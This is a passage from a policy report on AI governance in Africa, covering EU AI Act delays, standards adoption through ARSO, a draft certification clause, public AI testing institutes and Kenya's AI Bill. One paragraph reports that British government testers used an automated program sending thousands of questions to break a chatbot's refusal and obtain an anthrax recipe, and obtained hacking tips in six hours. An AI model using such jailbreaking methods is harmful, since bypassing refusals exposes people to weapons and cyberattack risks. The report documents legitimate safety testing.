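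Opponents can reply that the Act never made its duties depend on standards. A bank can keep records, assign a person to oversee its credit-scoring system and test it for bias without waiting for a standards committee. Until it has to, loan applicants go without that protection for sixteen more months. In November 2026 civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to Uuk.

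The delay also has a lasting effect, because a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the duties start can generally keep selling it without certification, as long as the design stays the same. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could reach new employers in 2029 without meeting the requirements. Every month of delay adds products to this exempt group and gives their makers a reason not to improve them.

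Another question is who gains from slow work. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting. The Commission disputes this, citing a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. Neither side can easily prove its point, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. Nobody has shown that companies slowed the work on purpose. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

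Some delay seems to have been unavoidable by mid-2026, because authorities that had not yet been set up could not check conformity. But the EU postponed too much. It could have started the duties that need no technical standard, such as record-keeping and human oversight, and delayed only those that depend on missing measurements. The Commission also did not use its power under the AI Act to write its own "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so and was considering guidance instead. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) describes the Commission's proposal for a new standardisation law, which would give common specifications a larger role.

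The Commission first proposed starting the high-risk duties once standards or other support were ready, and no later than the present dates. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which was wise, because making a duty wait for standards gives its opponents a reason to delay the standards.

### Adopt, adapt or write

The African Organisation for Standardisation (ARSO) is the obvious body to carry out the standards clause in the African Union's strategy. It had 42 member countries and more than 80 technical committees in March 2024, according to Engineering News' *African experts meet to discuss auto industry standardisation*.

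**Adopting** international standards is the quickest option. The ISO/IEC committee had published 44 standards on AI by July 2026 and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. An agreement that ARSO and ISO signed in Kigali in October 2025 is meant to speed up adoption across Africa (ISO, 2025). Foreign suppliers may already hold the certificates, so requiring them would cost those suppliers little. However, the standards reflect the concerns of whoever wrote them, and a general standard won't include a test of whether a chatbot understands Hausa.

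**Adapting** means keeping the international text and adding local requirements, such as tests in national languages or operation on a weak connection. Additions create little extra work as long as they stay in a separate annex. If ARSO rewrote the main text, suppliers would need a second audit, and ARSO would have to revise its version for each new international edition.

**Writing African standards** would give the continent full control. Europe tried this for quality management after rejecting the ISO text, and it took three years even with far more money and experts than ARSO has. Few certifiers outside Africa would learn a separate African management standard, so suppliers might ignore it.

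It seems best for ARSO to adopt the international standards on vocabulary and management, and to write one short standard of its own on testing AI products in African languages. Nobody else is likely to write that standard, and the benchmarks and joint exercises of the past two years provide much of the method.

African countries should also try to influence the international texts before adopting them, but they currently hold few of the positions that would help. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists 17 leadership and secretariat posts in the AI committee and its working groups. Avashlin Moodley of South Africa, who helps lead a joint group with ISO's language committee, is the only African in these posts. ISO's published list of the 28 outside organisations with formal links to the AI committee includes the European Commission, the OECD and UNESCO, but not the African Union or ARSO.

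Lack of interest in ISO doesn't explain this. At least 15 African standards bodies were full members of an ISO committee on toilets that work without sewers, according to ANSI's *Participation ISO/PC 305 Sustainable Non-sewered Sanitation Systems*. The subject mattered to them, and they could shape the committee's work early.

Money is a more likely obstacle. The EU pays a total of about €4.2 million a year to four organisations representing small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions so that they can take part in standards work of all kinds, and they still complain that the process is expensive and slow. A continental programme could start much smaller, by paying for five or six experts to follow the working groups on testing and language. Countries can also use the scheme in ISO's *Guidance on twinning*, which pairs a less experienced standards body with a partner that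 trains it. The African Union and ARSO could apply for the formal link that the European Commission already has, which would give them access to the committee's documents.

### Accepting certificates across borders

A supplier that sells the same chatbot in Kenya, Malawi and Zambia shouldn't need three audits of the same management system. Under mutual recognition, each country accepts certificates and test results from the others if it trusts whoever issued them.

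South Africa, Kenya, Egypt and several other countries already have national accreditation bodies. Many states do not, but two regional bodies, SADCAS in southern Africa and SOAC in West Africa, fill some of the gap. A country like Malawi can therefore rely on accredited certifiers without setting up its own accreditation body. However, the accreditation bodies' expertise is mostly in laboratories, food and factories, so they would have to recruit or borrow people who can judge an AI auditor.

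The African Continental Free Trade Area, which covers 54 AU member states, provides a legal starting point. Its rules on technical barriers to trade commit members to cooperate on standards, accreditation and conformity assessment. But these rules are part of the protocol on goods, and a chatbot that runs on a server in California may well count as a service. States would do better to settle this question in a short agreement on AI certificates than to leave it to a trade dispute. Harmonisation has been slow even for ordinary products. Kenya News Agency's *Assembly calls for harmonised standards to boost intra-African trade* (2026) describes a meeting in Mombasa where delegates from more than 40 countries heard another appeal to harmonise standards and quality control.

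Mutual recognition also needs limits. Zambia can safely accept a Kenyan certificate for a supplier's management system, but a Kenyan test in Swahili doesn't show how well a model answers in Bemba. An agreement should therefore list which results members must accept and let each country run the language tests that nobody else has done. It should also let a country refuse a certificate if it publishes its reasons, because otherwise one careless certifier could give a supplier access to every member's market.

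### A draft clause

This clause requires suppliers to hold a certificate to sell to the state, in addition to the separate product test. To avoid a delay like Europe's, it fixes the start date, so a late standard changes only which document suppliers must follow. The African standard in paragraph 3 does not exist yet, and the dates assume that ARSO starts work on it in 2027.

1. The duties in this clause fall on any firm that supplies an AI system to a public body. A firm with fewer than 50 employees may sign a declaration of conformity instead of obtaining the certificate in paragraph 3.
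2. The clause covers systems that advise patients, help decide on loans or benefits, or help direct the police.
3. The supplier must hold a certificate of conformity with ISO/IEC 42001:2023 or EN 18286:2026 that covers the product it supplies. The certifier's accreditation must come from a body that belongs to an international recognition arrangement. The supplier must also test the product under ARSO's standard for AI systems in African languages. The Office accepts certificates and test results from any African state that accepts its own, except for languages that the test did not cover. No certificate replaces a test of the product.
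4. These duties start on 1 January 2029. If ARSO has not published its standard by 30 June 2028, the Office publishes an interim test method by 30 September 2028, which applies until six months after ARSO's standard appears. The start date does not change. By 1 January 2031, and every two years after that, the Office reviews the standards and editions named here. A new edition takes effect only when the Office announces it.
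5. The supplier sends the Office the certificate, the full audit report and the test results before the contract starts, and reports any suspension of the certificate within five working days. The Office publishes a list of valid certificates and the limits of what each one covers.
6. A public body may not sign or renew a contract without these documents. If a certificate or declaration proves false, the public body may end the contract, and the Office stops accepting that certifier's work until the accreditation body has investigated.
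7. Suppliers pay for their own certificates and a fixed fee into a common fund. The Office uses the fund to recheck one supplier in ten each year, chosen at random, with an assessor whom the supplier does not choose. The finance ministry pays for free public access to the standards named in this clause.

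## Setting up a public testing institute

The draft clauses on evaluation and certificates rely on testers whom the supplier does not choose. Somebody has to employ them, train them and keep the test questions secret. Several governments have given this work to an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and advises ministers, usually without the power to punish companies.

A public testing institute, unlike a regulator, cannot order a company to fix its model. If it gets dangerous advice out of a chatbot, it can tell the developer, warn the rest of government and publish the result. Companies will probably show more to a body that can't fine them, but they can also stop showing it anything, as Britain found in September 2026. The EU's AI Office can both test a model and fine its provider.

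The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the British testers work. Four of them asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then ran a program that sent the chatbot thousands of questions until it supplied a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The testers pass such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back.

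It is less clear how much the developers disclose. UK AISI advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The Star reports that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies explain their safeguards but not their training.

### Seven institutes compared

| Country | Start | Host | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
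| UK | November 2023 | Science ministry | £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff |
| US | November 2023 | NIST, the standards agency | About $10 million in 2026 | No reliable figure |
| Japan | February 2024 | A government technology agency | No reliable figure | A few dozen in 2025 |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the host centre from 2022, for wider work too | No reliable figure |
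| South Korea | November 2024 | A state research institute, ETRI | No reliable figure | About 30 planned at the start |
| India | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, working through universities | Roughly $2.4 million for "safe and trusted AI" in a five-year programme | No reliable figure |
| Australia | Announced November 2025, opened 2026 | Industry department | A$29.9 million to establish it | No reliable figure |

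Only the British and American budgets are annual and recent. Most of the other figures date from each institute's founding, and they cover different periods, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

None of the seven institutes can fine a developer or force it to hand over a model. South Korea's AI Basic Act gives the country's institute a legal basis and a list of tasks, but the ministry keeps the power to punish.

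Access to unreleased models is uneven. When Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test it, according to The Star. The institute published its findings six days later. The institutes in Japan, Singapore, South Korea, India and Australia had to rely on public information about the model. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, the British institute had not had early access either.

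Access to models seems to depend more on being in the developer's own country than on budget. The American centre has about a ninth of the British institute's budget, yet it had Mythos 5.1 to test and the British institute did not. An African institute can't gain that advantage by spending more.

### What the new names changed

In February 2025, a British minister renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The minister told a security conference in Munich that protecting the country and protecting its citizens from crime would be founding principles of its approach (ADS, *UK AI Security Institute established*, 2025). The government added that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its research on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control continued much as before.

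The United States went further in June 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary presented the new name as a break with regulation. The centre now concentrates on national security risks and also examines foreign models, especially Chinese ones.

These changes narrow the range of test results that a country importing AI can borrow from abroad. The British and American institutes still produce evidence on whether a model can help someone develop a bioweapon, but they are less likely to find out whether a lending tool treats applicants from one district unfairly. A bank regulator in Accra will have to get that evidence elsewhere or test the tool itself.

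### The international network and Kenya's seat

The institutes work together through a network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Members chose to work on synthetic content risks, testing of general-purpose models, and risk assessments for advanced systems. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* lists six principles they agreed on for risk assessments, including transparency and reproducibility.

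The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator. Its main task is now the narrower, more technical one of agreeing on how to measure what models do, partly through joint tests. It cannot approve a model or require a member to share a secret result.

Kenya is the only African member. Segun and colleagues list the others as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They say all of these had set up an institute by August 2025, but Australia had not, so Kenya was not the only country to join before it had one.

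Kenya's representative at the first meeting was Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology. In his speech, quoted by the Kenya News Agency, he described the network as a platform for technical expertise that should make innovation "accessible to all nations". Kenyan testers have since taken part in two joint exercises. But a seat that depends on an envoy can lose its value when the envoy changes jobs. A unit of two or three people in a Kenyan ministry or university would give the country a place to keep what its testers learn.

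Kenya also represents only itself in the network. The EU is a member in its own right, which gives the African Union (AU) a precedent if it wants to apply. Until then, Kenya could share the network's test methods with other African governments at almost no cost.

### Who has proposed what for Africa

The centre of excellence in the AU's own strategy would only analyse risks, and nothing in the clause requires it to test a model.

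Segun and colleagues want an African AI Safety Institute that would test models developed in Africa, study risks in the region and propose policies. It would also set up local teams to work on particular problems, such as disinformation, and seek advanced computing power to evaluate frontier models. The paper does not specify a host, a budget or a starting date. The emphasis on African models is also odd, because most of the systems that African hospitals and banks buy run on foreign models.

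Wiaterek and colleagues propose two steps, both through the Africa AI Council, a body that advises governments on AI. The Council would immediately convene a working group of African experts to draft a common position on AI safety and speak for the region abroad. The working group would lead to a permanent task force, which would check that models in use meet safety standards. Possible hosts include the ILINA Program and the Wits MIND Institute in Johannesburg. As countries built their own units, the task force would become a forum for exchanging methods.

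They argue for starting regionally to save time, since plans for national AI governance often run for 12 to 24 months or longer and many countries lack the people to begin sooner. This argument is convincing. Their claim that Africa was excluded from the international network is less convincing, since Kenya had attended the network's first meeting six months earlier.

These proposals come from a small group of people. Wiaterek and Abungu also co-wrote the 2025 paper by Segun and colleagues. So did Jonathan Shock and Rachel Adams, who lead a new hub in Cape Town that would be an obvious host for an institute. They know the subject as well as anyone on the continent, but a government choosing a host should invite other bids.

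### What the Africa AI Council has done

The Africa AI Council belongs to Smart Africa, an alliance of governments and companies that originated in Kigali. It is not an AU body, although the AU Commission helped choose its members. Smart Africa's board formally established the council in November 2025. *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (allAfrica, 2025) lists seven ministers, including Kenya's, and eight independent members. The independent members include managers from Google, Microsoft and the telecom company Orange, as well as two specialists in AI for African languages.

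The Africa AI Council held its first in-person meeting in Barcelona in March 2026, alongside a telecoms trade fair. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) reports progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships but doesn't name any decisions. The Council has six working groups, on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance, but none on safety.

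On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched the AI Leaders Collective to help these groups. Experts from Africa and elsewhere will work in short "sprints", each on a single question from one of the groups. Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no dates for the first sprints.

Nineteen months after the proposal by Wiaterek and colleagues, neither the safety working group nor the task force seems to exist. The governance group could start cheaply by asking for a sprint on a narrow question, such as which tests a ministry should require before it buys a health chatbot. Council members who work for AI companies should stay out of any decision about who tests those companies' products.

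### What already exists on the ground

The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance opened the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security in late September 2025, according to Julius (2025), in *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*. The British foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) fund it. IDRC describes the hub as the twelfth laboratory in its African AI programme and the first to deal with policy and governance. Much of the hub's current work is research and teaching. One large project builds registers of the harm that AI does to women and girls, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). The hub would have to hire testers before it could do the job that Segun and colleagues describe.

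Eswatini has taken a different route, through its national standards body. The Eswatini Standards Authority and the company AICE Africa opened an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane on 27 October 2026. The testing laboratory is only a proposal so far, and the centre will begin by modernising the authority's own operations, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026). The centre also plans to help businesses adopt AI, and may later certify AI systems. These two activities need separate staff and funding, or the centre could certify systems it had helped to install.

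Rwanda's government approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency in June 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*). The agency could house a national testing unit, though an agency with a duty to promote AI would have a reason to test it leniently.

### Four forms an institute could take

| Form | Cost | Speed | Independence | Access to models | Keeping staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
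| One continental institute | Low for each country | Slow; many governments must agree | Good, if no single state or donor dominates | Best chance of a joint agreement | Can offer careers and international pay |
| University host | Lowest to start | Months | Good on paper; depends on donors | Weak without an official mandate | Fellows and students move on |
| Network of national units | Highest in total | Fast in a few states, slow in most | Varies with the ministry | Weak for each unit, but close to public buyers | One departure can cripple a unit |
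| Testing bought from outside | Pay per test | Weeks | Doubtful if the tester also works for developers | Depends on the tester's own agreements | No staff to lose, and little learned |

**A continental institute** would have the most bargaining power with developers, because it could negotiate for dozens of countries at once. It would also need a host country, a legal agreement and reliable contributions from its members. The AU took eight months to get from a request for an expert group to the group's terms of reference, and setting up an institute with offices and staff will take longer.

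**A university** already has offices, ethics committees and a payroll. A government can give it official standing by designating an existing university centre as the national institute, as Singapore did. A university's weakness as a host is its funding. The Global Center has carried out other projects with Google and Meta, and Google fully funded one of its courses. This doesn't prove that it would be lenient with either company, but a host that tests a company's models should take no money from that company for anything.

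**National units** are closest to the hospitals and banks that use AI, and to the regulators that can act on a result, but their small size is a problem. If ten countries each hire three people, they pay thirty salaries between them, and every unit needs its own specialists in language, medicine and security. Each unit also loses a third of its staff when one person leaves.

**Buying tests** suits a ministry with one urgent contract, but there are few sellers, and probably none with nurses who can grade answers in Bemba. A tester that earns most of its income from developers may also hesitate to embarrass them. The testing contract should require the tester to name its other customers and to hand over the questions, data and methods when the work ends.

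For most of the region, it seems best to start the institute at a university, under a written mandate from the AU or a group of governments, and to buy the occasional specialist test from outside. National regulators could each send one person to work there for a few months and bring its methods back. After three years, the governments could decide whether the results justify a separate continental institute. A host in Cape Town would need partners in French- and Arabic-speaking countries from the start, or it will test mainly in the languages its own staff can read.

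### Developers may refuse access

A developer that refused the British institute access can easily refuse a new institute in Africa. This matters less if the new institute mainly tests finished products, as under the draft evaluation clause, because the purchase contract then includes access. Anyone can also download and test open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model itself, and cheap local products often run on them.

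Governments could improve their chances of getting companies to cooperate by negotiating together. Segun and colleagues propose an annual AU forum to do this, which would seek better terms and stronger safeguards from technology companies. A realistic first request would be for a developer's full existing safety results, with trade secrets removed. The institute should plan for some companies to refuse.

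### Computing power is scarce

Segun and colleagues themselves warn that African groups lack the computing power for complex automated evaluations of frontier models. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists computing power and connectivity among the constraints governments cite most often, and adds that a concentrated world market affects who can get chips. The Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa’s artificial intelligence sovereignty* argues that the continent will not achieve its governance ambitions without massive investment in electricity, connectivity and computing.

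That may be true of building models, but testing them takes far less. When a tester sends questions to a commercial chatbot, the developer's machines do the work. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, each question and answer together uses 1,000 tokens (the word fragments by which developers charge), and the price is $10 per million tokens:

10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million tokens, which cost $100

Testing an open-weight model requires renting chips. Renting eight chips for 500 hours, at an assumed $3 an hour each, would cost $12,000. Testing costs much more for AI agents that work for hours on each task and need many attempts, so a small institute should leave most of those tests to others.

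If the institute rents computing power, its supplier may also sell the models being tested, as some of the largest cloud companies do. The institute should therefore have a second supplier and keep its test questions off machines owned by the company it is testing.

### The money might do more for existing regulators

A small institute would cost about $1 million a year. The same money would pay for eight incident desks with three people each, at $40,000 per official. A data protection authority with no investigators would surely benefit more from two new staff than from a laboratory in another country. Test results are also of little use if nobody has the power to act on them.

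It seems right for a single small country to staff its regulator before setting up a testing institute. The argument for doing so is weaker for a region, because fifty-five regulators can't each employ people who know how to test a medical chatbot in several languages. Without such people, they have to rely on the supplier's claims. A shared institute could reserve, say, half of its testing time for regulators' requests, which would also keep it from drifting into research that no government uses.

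Keeping staff may be harder than funding their salaries. Britain pays its testers, apart from senior leaders, up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies to join. The Star reports that some call the job a government "tour of duty". An African institute can use the same idea by offering contracts of two or three years with a paid handover at the end. It could also recruit people whom visa rules keep out of London and San Francisco, as the organisers of a research fellowship in Cape Town already have in mind.

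Staff also need conflict-of-interest rules from the first day. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the British institute, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. An African institute should require everyone who chooses tests or signs reports to do the same.

### A small budget and a large one

The small budget below is for an institute with eight permanent staff that tests ten products a year, each in five languages. The cost of the fellows comes from Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, which puts each place in Cape Town at about $20,500, including a stipend, accommodation and a share of the managers' pay. The language tests follow the design in the 25-language example and cost about $1,700 per language for writing and grading, including the English comparison. The salaries, computing and office costs are assumptions that a finance ministry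 should replace with local prices.

The large budget is Britain's, from UK AISI. Its pay line is 100 technical staff times the top salary The Star reports, which gives a rough upper estimate of their pay before pensions and taxes.

| Item | Small institute, per year | Large institute, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Four senior at $90,000 and four junior at $40,000: $520,000 | 100 at £145,000: £14.5 million |
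| Outside researchers | Six fellows: $123,000 | Part of a grant programme worth over £15 million in total, some of it partners' money |
| Language tests | 50 at $1,700: $85,000 | No separate figure |
| Computing | $50,000 | Priority use of public supercomputers worth over £1.5 billion |
| Office, security, travel and legal advice | $120,000 | Within the remaining £51.5 million, with leaders, policy staff and other research |
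| Reserve of 10% | $90,000 | No separate figure |
| **Total** | **About $990,000** | **£66 million (about $88 million)** |

Salaries make up more than half of the small budget, so they are the figure to check first. If the institute had to pay its four senior testers the British maximum, the total would rise to about $1.45 million. Doubling the computing budget would make little difference to the total.

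An equal split of $990,000 among the AU's 55 members comes to $18,000 each, or just under $50,000 each if only twenty pay. Suppliers could cover the language tests by paying about $8,500 per product into a common fund. Governments should pay the salaries and commit three years' money at the start, because few good testers will leave a secure job for a post with one year of funding.

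## Giving regulators the powers, staff and money to enforce

When a testing institute finds that a health chatbot recommends dangerous doses, a regulator has to make the supplier fix the chatbot. The draft clauses give this job to "the Office", which will need legal powers that an institute lacks, staff who know how to use them, and funding that the companies it regulates cannot cut off.

### Four powers and the skills behind them

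| Power | What the Office does with it | Who it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Gets the logs, test results, contracts and record of changes | A lawyer, and an engineer who knows which records exist |
| Inspect the system | Repeats the dangerous question and looks for similar failures | A tester, and a nurse or loan officer who can judge the answers |
| Order correction or withdrawal | Makes the supplier fix the fault or stop the service | Somebody who knows what a clinic will do without the tool |
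| Fine | Makes breaking the rules more expensive than following them | An accountant, and a lawyer who can win an appeal |

**Documents.** A useful request for documents names the product, the dates and the records, such as the standing instructions that the telecom firm gave the chatbot in March and every change since. A request for "all relevant information" will probably bring back only promotional material. The European Union began with the power to request information. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Starting with documents is sensible because they take little effort to collect and help a regulator decide what to inspect.

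The law should give inspectors an account on the AI system and a copy of its logs. Older laws usually describe inspection as entering a building, but a regulator in Lusaka cannot inspect a chatbot that way if it runs on servers in California.

**Correction and withdrawal.** An urgent order has to take effect before the investigation ends, and an appeal shouldn't suspend it automatically. Kenya has shown that an urgent order can work against a foreign company. In August 2023, within days of Worldcoin's public launch, the government suspended the company, which was scanning Kenyans' eyes in return for cryptocurrency. The High Court didn't order it to delete the data until May 2025. Stopping Worldcoin was quick partly because it needed staff and queues of people in Nairobi. An online service is harder to stop, so the Office also needs the power to give orders to resellers.

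**Fines.** Nigeria's competition regulator fined Meta $220 million in July 2024 over its treatment of Nigerian users' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. Meta had warned that it might withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country. Nigeria could take that risk because it has tens of millions of users, but a country of two million people probably couldn't, and would do better to rely on suspension and on its own contracts.

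### Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill

Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 would create a regulator with most of these powers. The bill was published on 19 February 2026 and had its first reading on 2 April, according to Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). Some accounts give 19 February as the date she tabled it.

The regulator would be an AI Commissioner, who would need a master's degree and at least ten years' experience. The Public Service Commission would pick three candidates, and the president would appoint one, with parliament's approval, for a five-year term that could be renewed once. The Commissioner could enter premises after reasonable notice, demand records, summon witnesses, issue enforcement orders and impose administrative fines. The office would also audit AI systems, investigate complaints, keep a public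 register of high-risk systems, run supervised trials for new products and teach the public about AI.

The bill sorts AI systems into four tiers:

| Tier | Which systems | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Those that pose "severe threats" | A ban, unless regulations make an exception |
| High risk | Those in critical sectors, including health, education, farming, finance, security, employment and public administration | The full set of duties |
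| Limited risk | Those with "moderate risks" | Disclosure to users |
| Minimal risk | Those with "negligible risks" | Disclosure to users |

Providers and deployers of high-risk systems would have to assess the risks and the effects on human rights before use, arrange human oversight, keep records for at least five years, and make the system's decisions explainable. Providers would also report to the Commissioner every year. Any provider or deployer whose system is likely to affect employment would have to assess that effect too. At every risk tier, users would have to be told what a system does, how far it is automated and how its maker deals with bias, so the bill treats limited and minimal risk alike.

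Someone who runs a banned system, or a high-risk one without the required assessment, could face a fine of up to 5 million shillings (about $38,000), two years in prison, or both. Breaking the disclosure rules or obstructing the Commissioner could bring a fine of up to 1 million shillings or six months in prison. Directors who knew of an offence and did not take proper care to prevent it would also be guilty.

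The bill requires annual reports but sets no duty to report a death or any other incident. It mentions enforcement "orders" without stating whether these include orders to withdraw a product. The text that the law firm Oraro reproduces also contains a drafting mistake. Clause 35 lists the offences, but its penalties refer to offences under section 34, which is about public bodies, and a defence lawyer could use this to contest a penalty.

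Critics disagree about whether the fines are too high or too low. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reports that a Senate committee rejected the bill in October because it considered the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry. But Onyango (2026), in *Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, calls the maximum fine "grossly insufficient" for multinational companies. Both criticisms can be right, because a fine of 5 million shillings could close a two-person start-up but would barely affect a large company.

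Suppose a supplier saves $200,000 by skipping the risk assessment, but must pay for the assessment and a $38,000 fine if the Commissioner finds out. Skipping is cheaper unless the chance of discovery exceeds 200,000 ÷ 238,000, or 84%. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but mainly for people who live in Kenya.

Onyango proposes a fine of at least 2% of revenue, with a separate, capped scheme for small firms. At 2% of Kenyan revenue, a start-up that earns $100,000 would pay $2,000 and a telecom company that earns $1 billion would pay $20 million.

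The bill has not become law. It had reached second reading by August without a recorded vote, according to Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026). On 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that the committee had advised the Senate not to proceed and to wait for a national AI policy. The full Senate does not seem to have voted on that advice yet.

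### A new office or the data protection commissioner

Supporters of a new office argue that older laws leave gaps. According to The Standard's *Kenya's AI Bill explained*, Nyamu argued in March that nobody foresaw AI's impact when parliament passed the laws on data protection and information technology. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Latif, 2026) notes that data protection law expects an organisation to collect data for a stated purpose, while developers usually train AI on data that people gave for something else. A wrong dose that involves no misuse of personal data also falls outside that law.

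Latif considers the office's independence the bill's most important structural contribution, but two provisions weaken it. The president could remove the Commissioner for "incompetence" on a minister's recommendation, after an investigation by the Public Service Commission. The same minister would pass the office's budget request to parliament.

The main arguments for relying on Kenya's existing data protection commissioner are that it would save time and avoid duplicating work. The Data Protection Act took effect in November 2019, and the first commissioner took office a year later. Since then the office has gained experience investigating companies and defending its decisions in court. In September 2023 it fined a digital lender nearly 3 million shillings over the use of people's contact details. Lending is also where AI affects many Kenyans most directly, since mobile lenders use it to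 decide who gets credit and at what price.

Overlap between regulators would be a serious problem under the bill. A bank's credit-scoring system could come under the AI Commissioner, the data protection commissioner and the Central Bank, and Latif points out that the bill has no procedure for settling conflicts between them. The bill also leaves the Central Bank off the new advisory committee. *Senate Introduces an AI Bill That Proposes an AI Commissioner* (Ngugi, 2026) argues that many of the harms fall within existing regulators' mandates, or could if those mandates were extended. CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, asks whether the new office could sit under the data protection commissioner. The draft's clause on the annual budget still refers to the "Data Commissioner" in one place, which shows how similar the two jobs are.

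For most African states, it seems better to start with a small AI unit inside the data protection authority and extend the authority's powers to harm that doesn't involve personal data. The health regulator and the central bank can keep their own cases and borrow the unit's specialists. A separate office may make sense later, if the unit has more serious cases than it can handle or the authority neglects them. A country without a working data protection authority should put the unit in whichever regulator already inspects companies, perhaps the telecom regulator.

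### Does the bill come too soon?

The Senate committee's advice follows an objection that critics had raised since the spring. Kenya began writing its national AI policy in November 2025 and had not finished it when the bill appeared. CIPIT argues that a policy would have given the law a foundation, and asks whether Kenya's AI industry is mature enough for binding rules. Bowmans' *Kenya* (2026) objects that the bill leaves the criteria for each tier to later regulations, so a business cannot tell which duties it will have.

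EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) describes this as an advantage because officials could adjust the rules as AI changes. That is true of details such as forms and test methods, but the argument is less convincing for deciding which systems the law covers, because that decision can expose a firm to prosecution.

Those who want the bill to proceed reply that AI is already making decisions about Kenyans. Onyango estimates that a full redraft would take 18 to 24 months, during which no binding AI law would apply. He instead recommends seven amendments, including provisions for accredited independent auditors, fair performance across Kenya's languages, and a method of measuring risk, to be published within a year.

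The critics are right about the four risk tiers, which the bill hardly defines. But that does not justify postponing the whole bill, because a regulator can demand a chatbot's logs after a child's overdose without knowing whether the chatbot is "high" or "limited" risk. Kenya could pass the investigative powers and a duty to report incidents now, for a short list of uses, and leave the tiers until the policy is ready. If parliament does wait, it should give the ministry a deadline for the policy, which could otherwise delay the law indefinitely.

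Latif reads the bill as placing duties on Kenyan deployers but none on the American companies whose models they use, a gap that even perfect timing would not close. She notes that South Korea put duties on foreign operators without creating a separate AI regulator. Onyango wants the bill amended to cover any AI system affecting people in Kenya.

### How few people enforce AI rules elsewhere

The EU's AI Office had 140 staff before its enforcement powers began, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people. The office supervises some of the richest companies in the world on behalf of 27 countries. The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does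 the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission has been hiring, but in October it still faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

National governments were slower. They had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that will enforce most of the Act, including its rules on the hiring tools and credit-scoring systems that affect people every day. At most eight of the 27 can have met that deadline, because only eight had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

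Nobody seems to collect the staff numbers and budgets of Africa's data protection authorities in one place. The published figures are hard to compare because South Africa's regulator, for example, also handles access to information, while Uganda's data protection office is part of a government technology agency. Segun and colleagues counted 36 African data protection laws, but that number is a poor guide to capacity because a country can pass a law years before it hires an investigator.

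Before giving an authority any AI work, a drafter should ask how many investigators it employs, how many cases each has open, how much money the treasury actually released to it last year, and how long its last serious case took. An authority with three investigators and a two-year backlog will not have time to investigate a chatbot, whatever powers the law gives it.

### Regulatory reliance in medicines

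Medicines regulators have dealt with this shortage for decades through regulatory reliance, in which they use a trusted agency's assessment but still make their own decisions and are accountable for them. The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on the practice in 2021.

Suppose the European Medicines Agency has already assessed a new malaria tablet, and the manufacturer wants to sell it in Zambia. The Zambian regulator works through the application in five steps:

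1. It obtains the full European assessment, since a press release or summary isn't enough.
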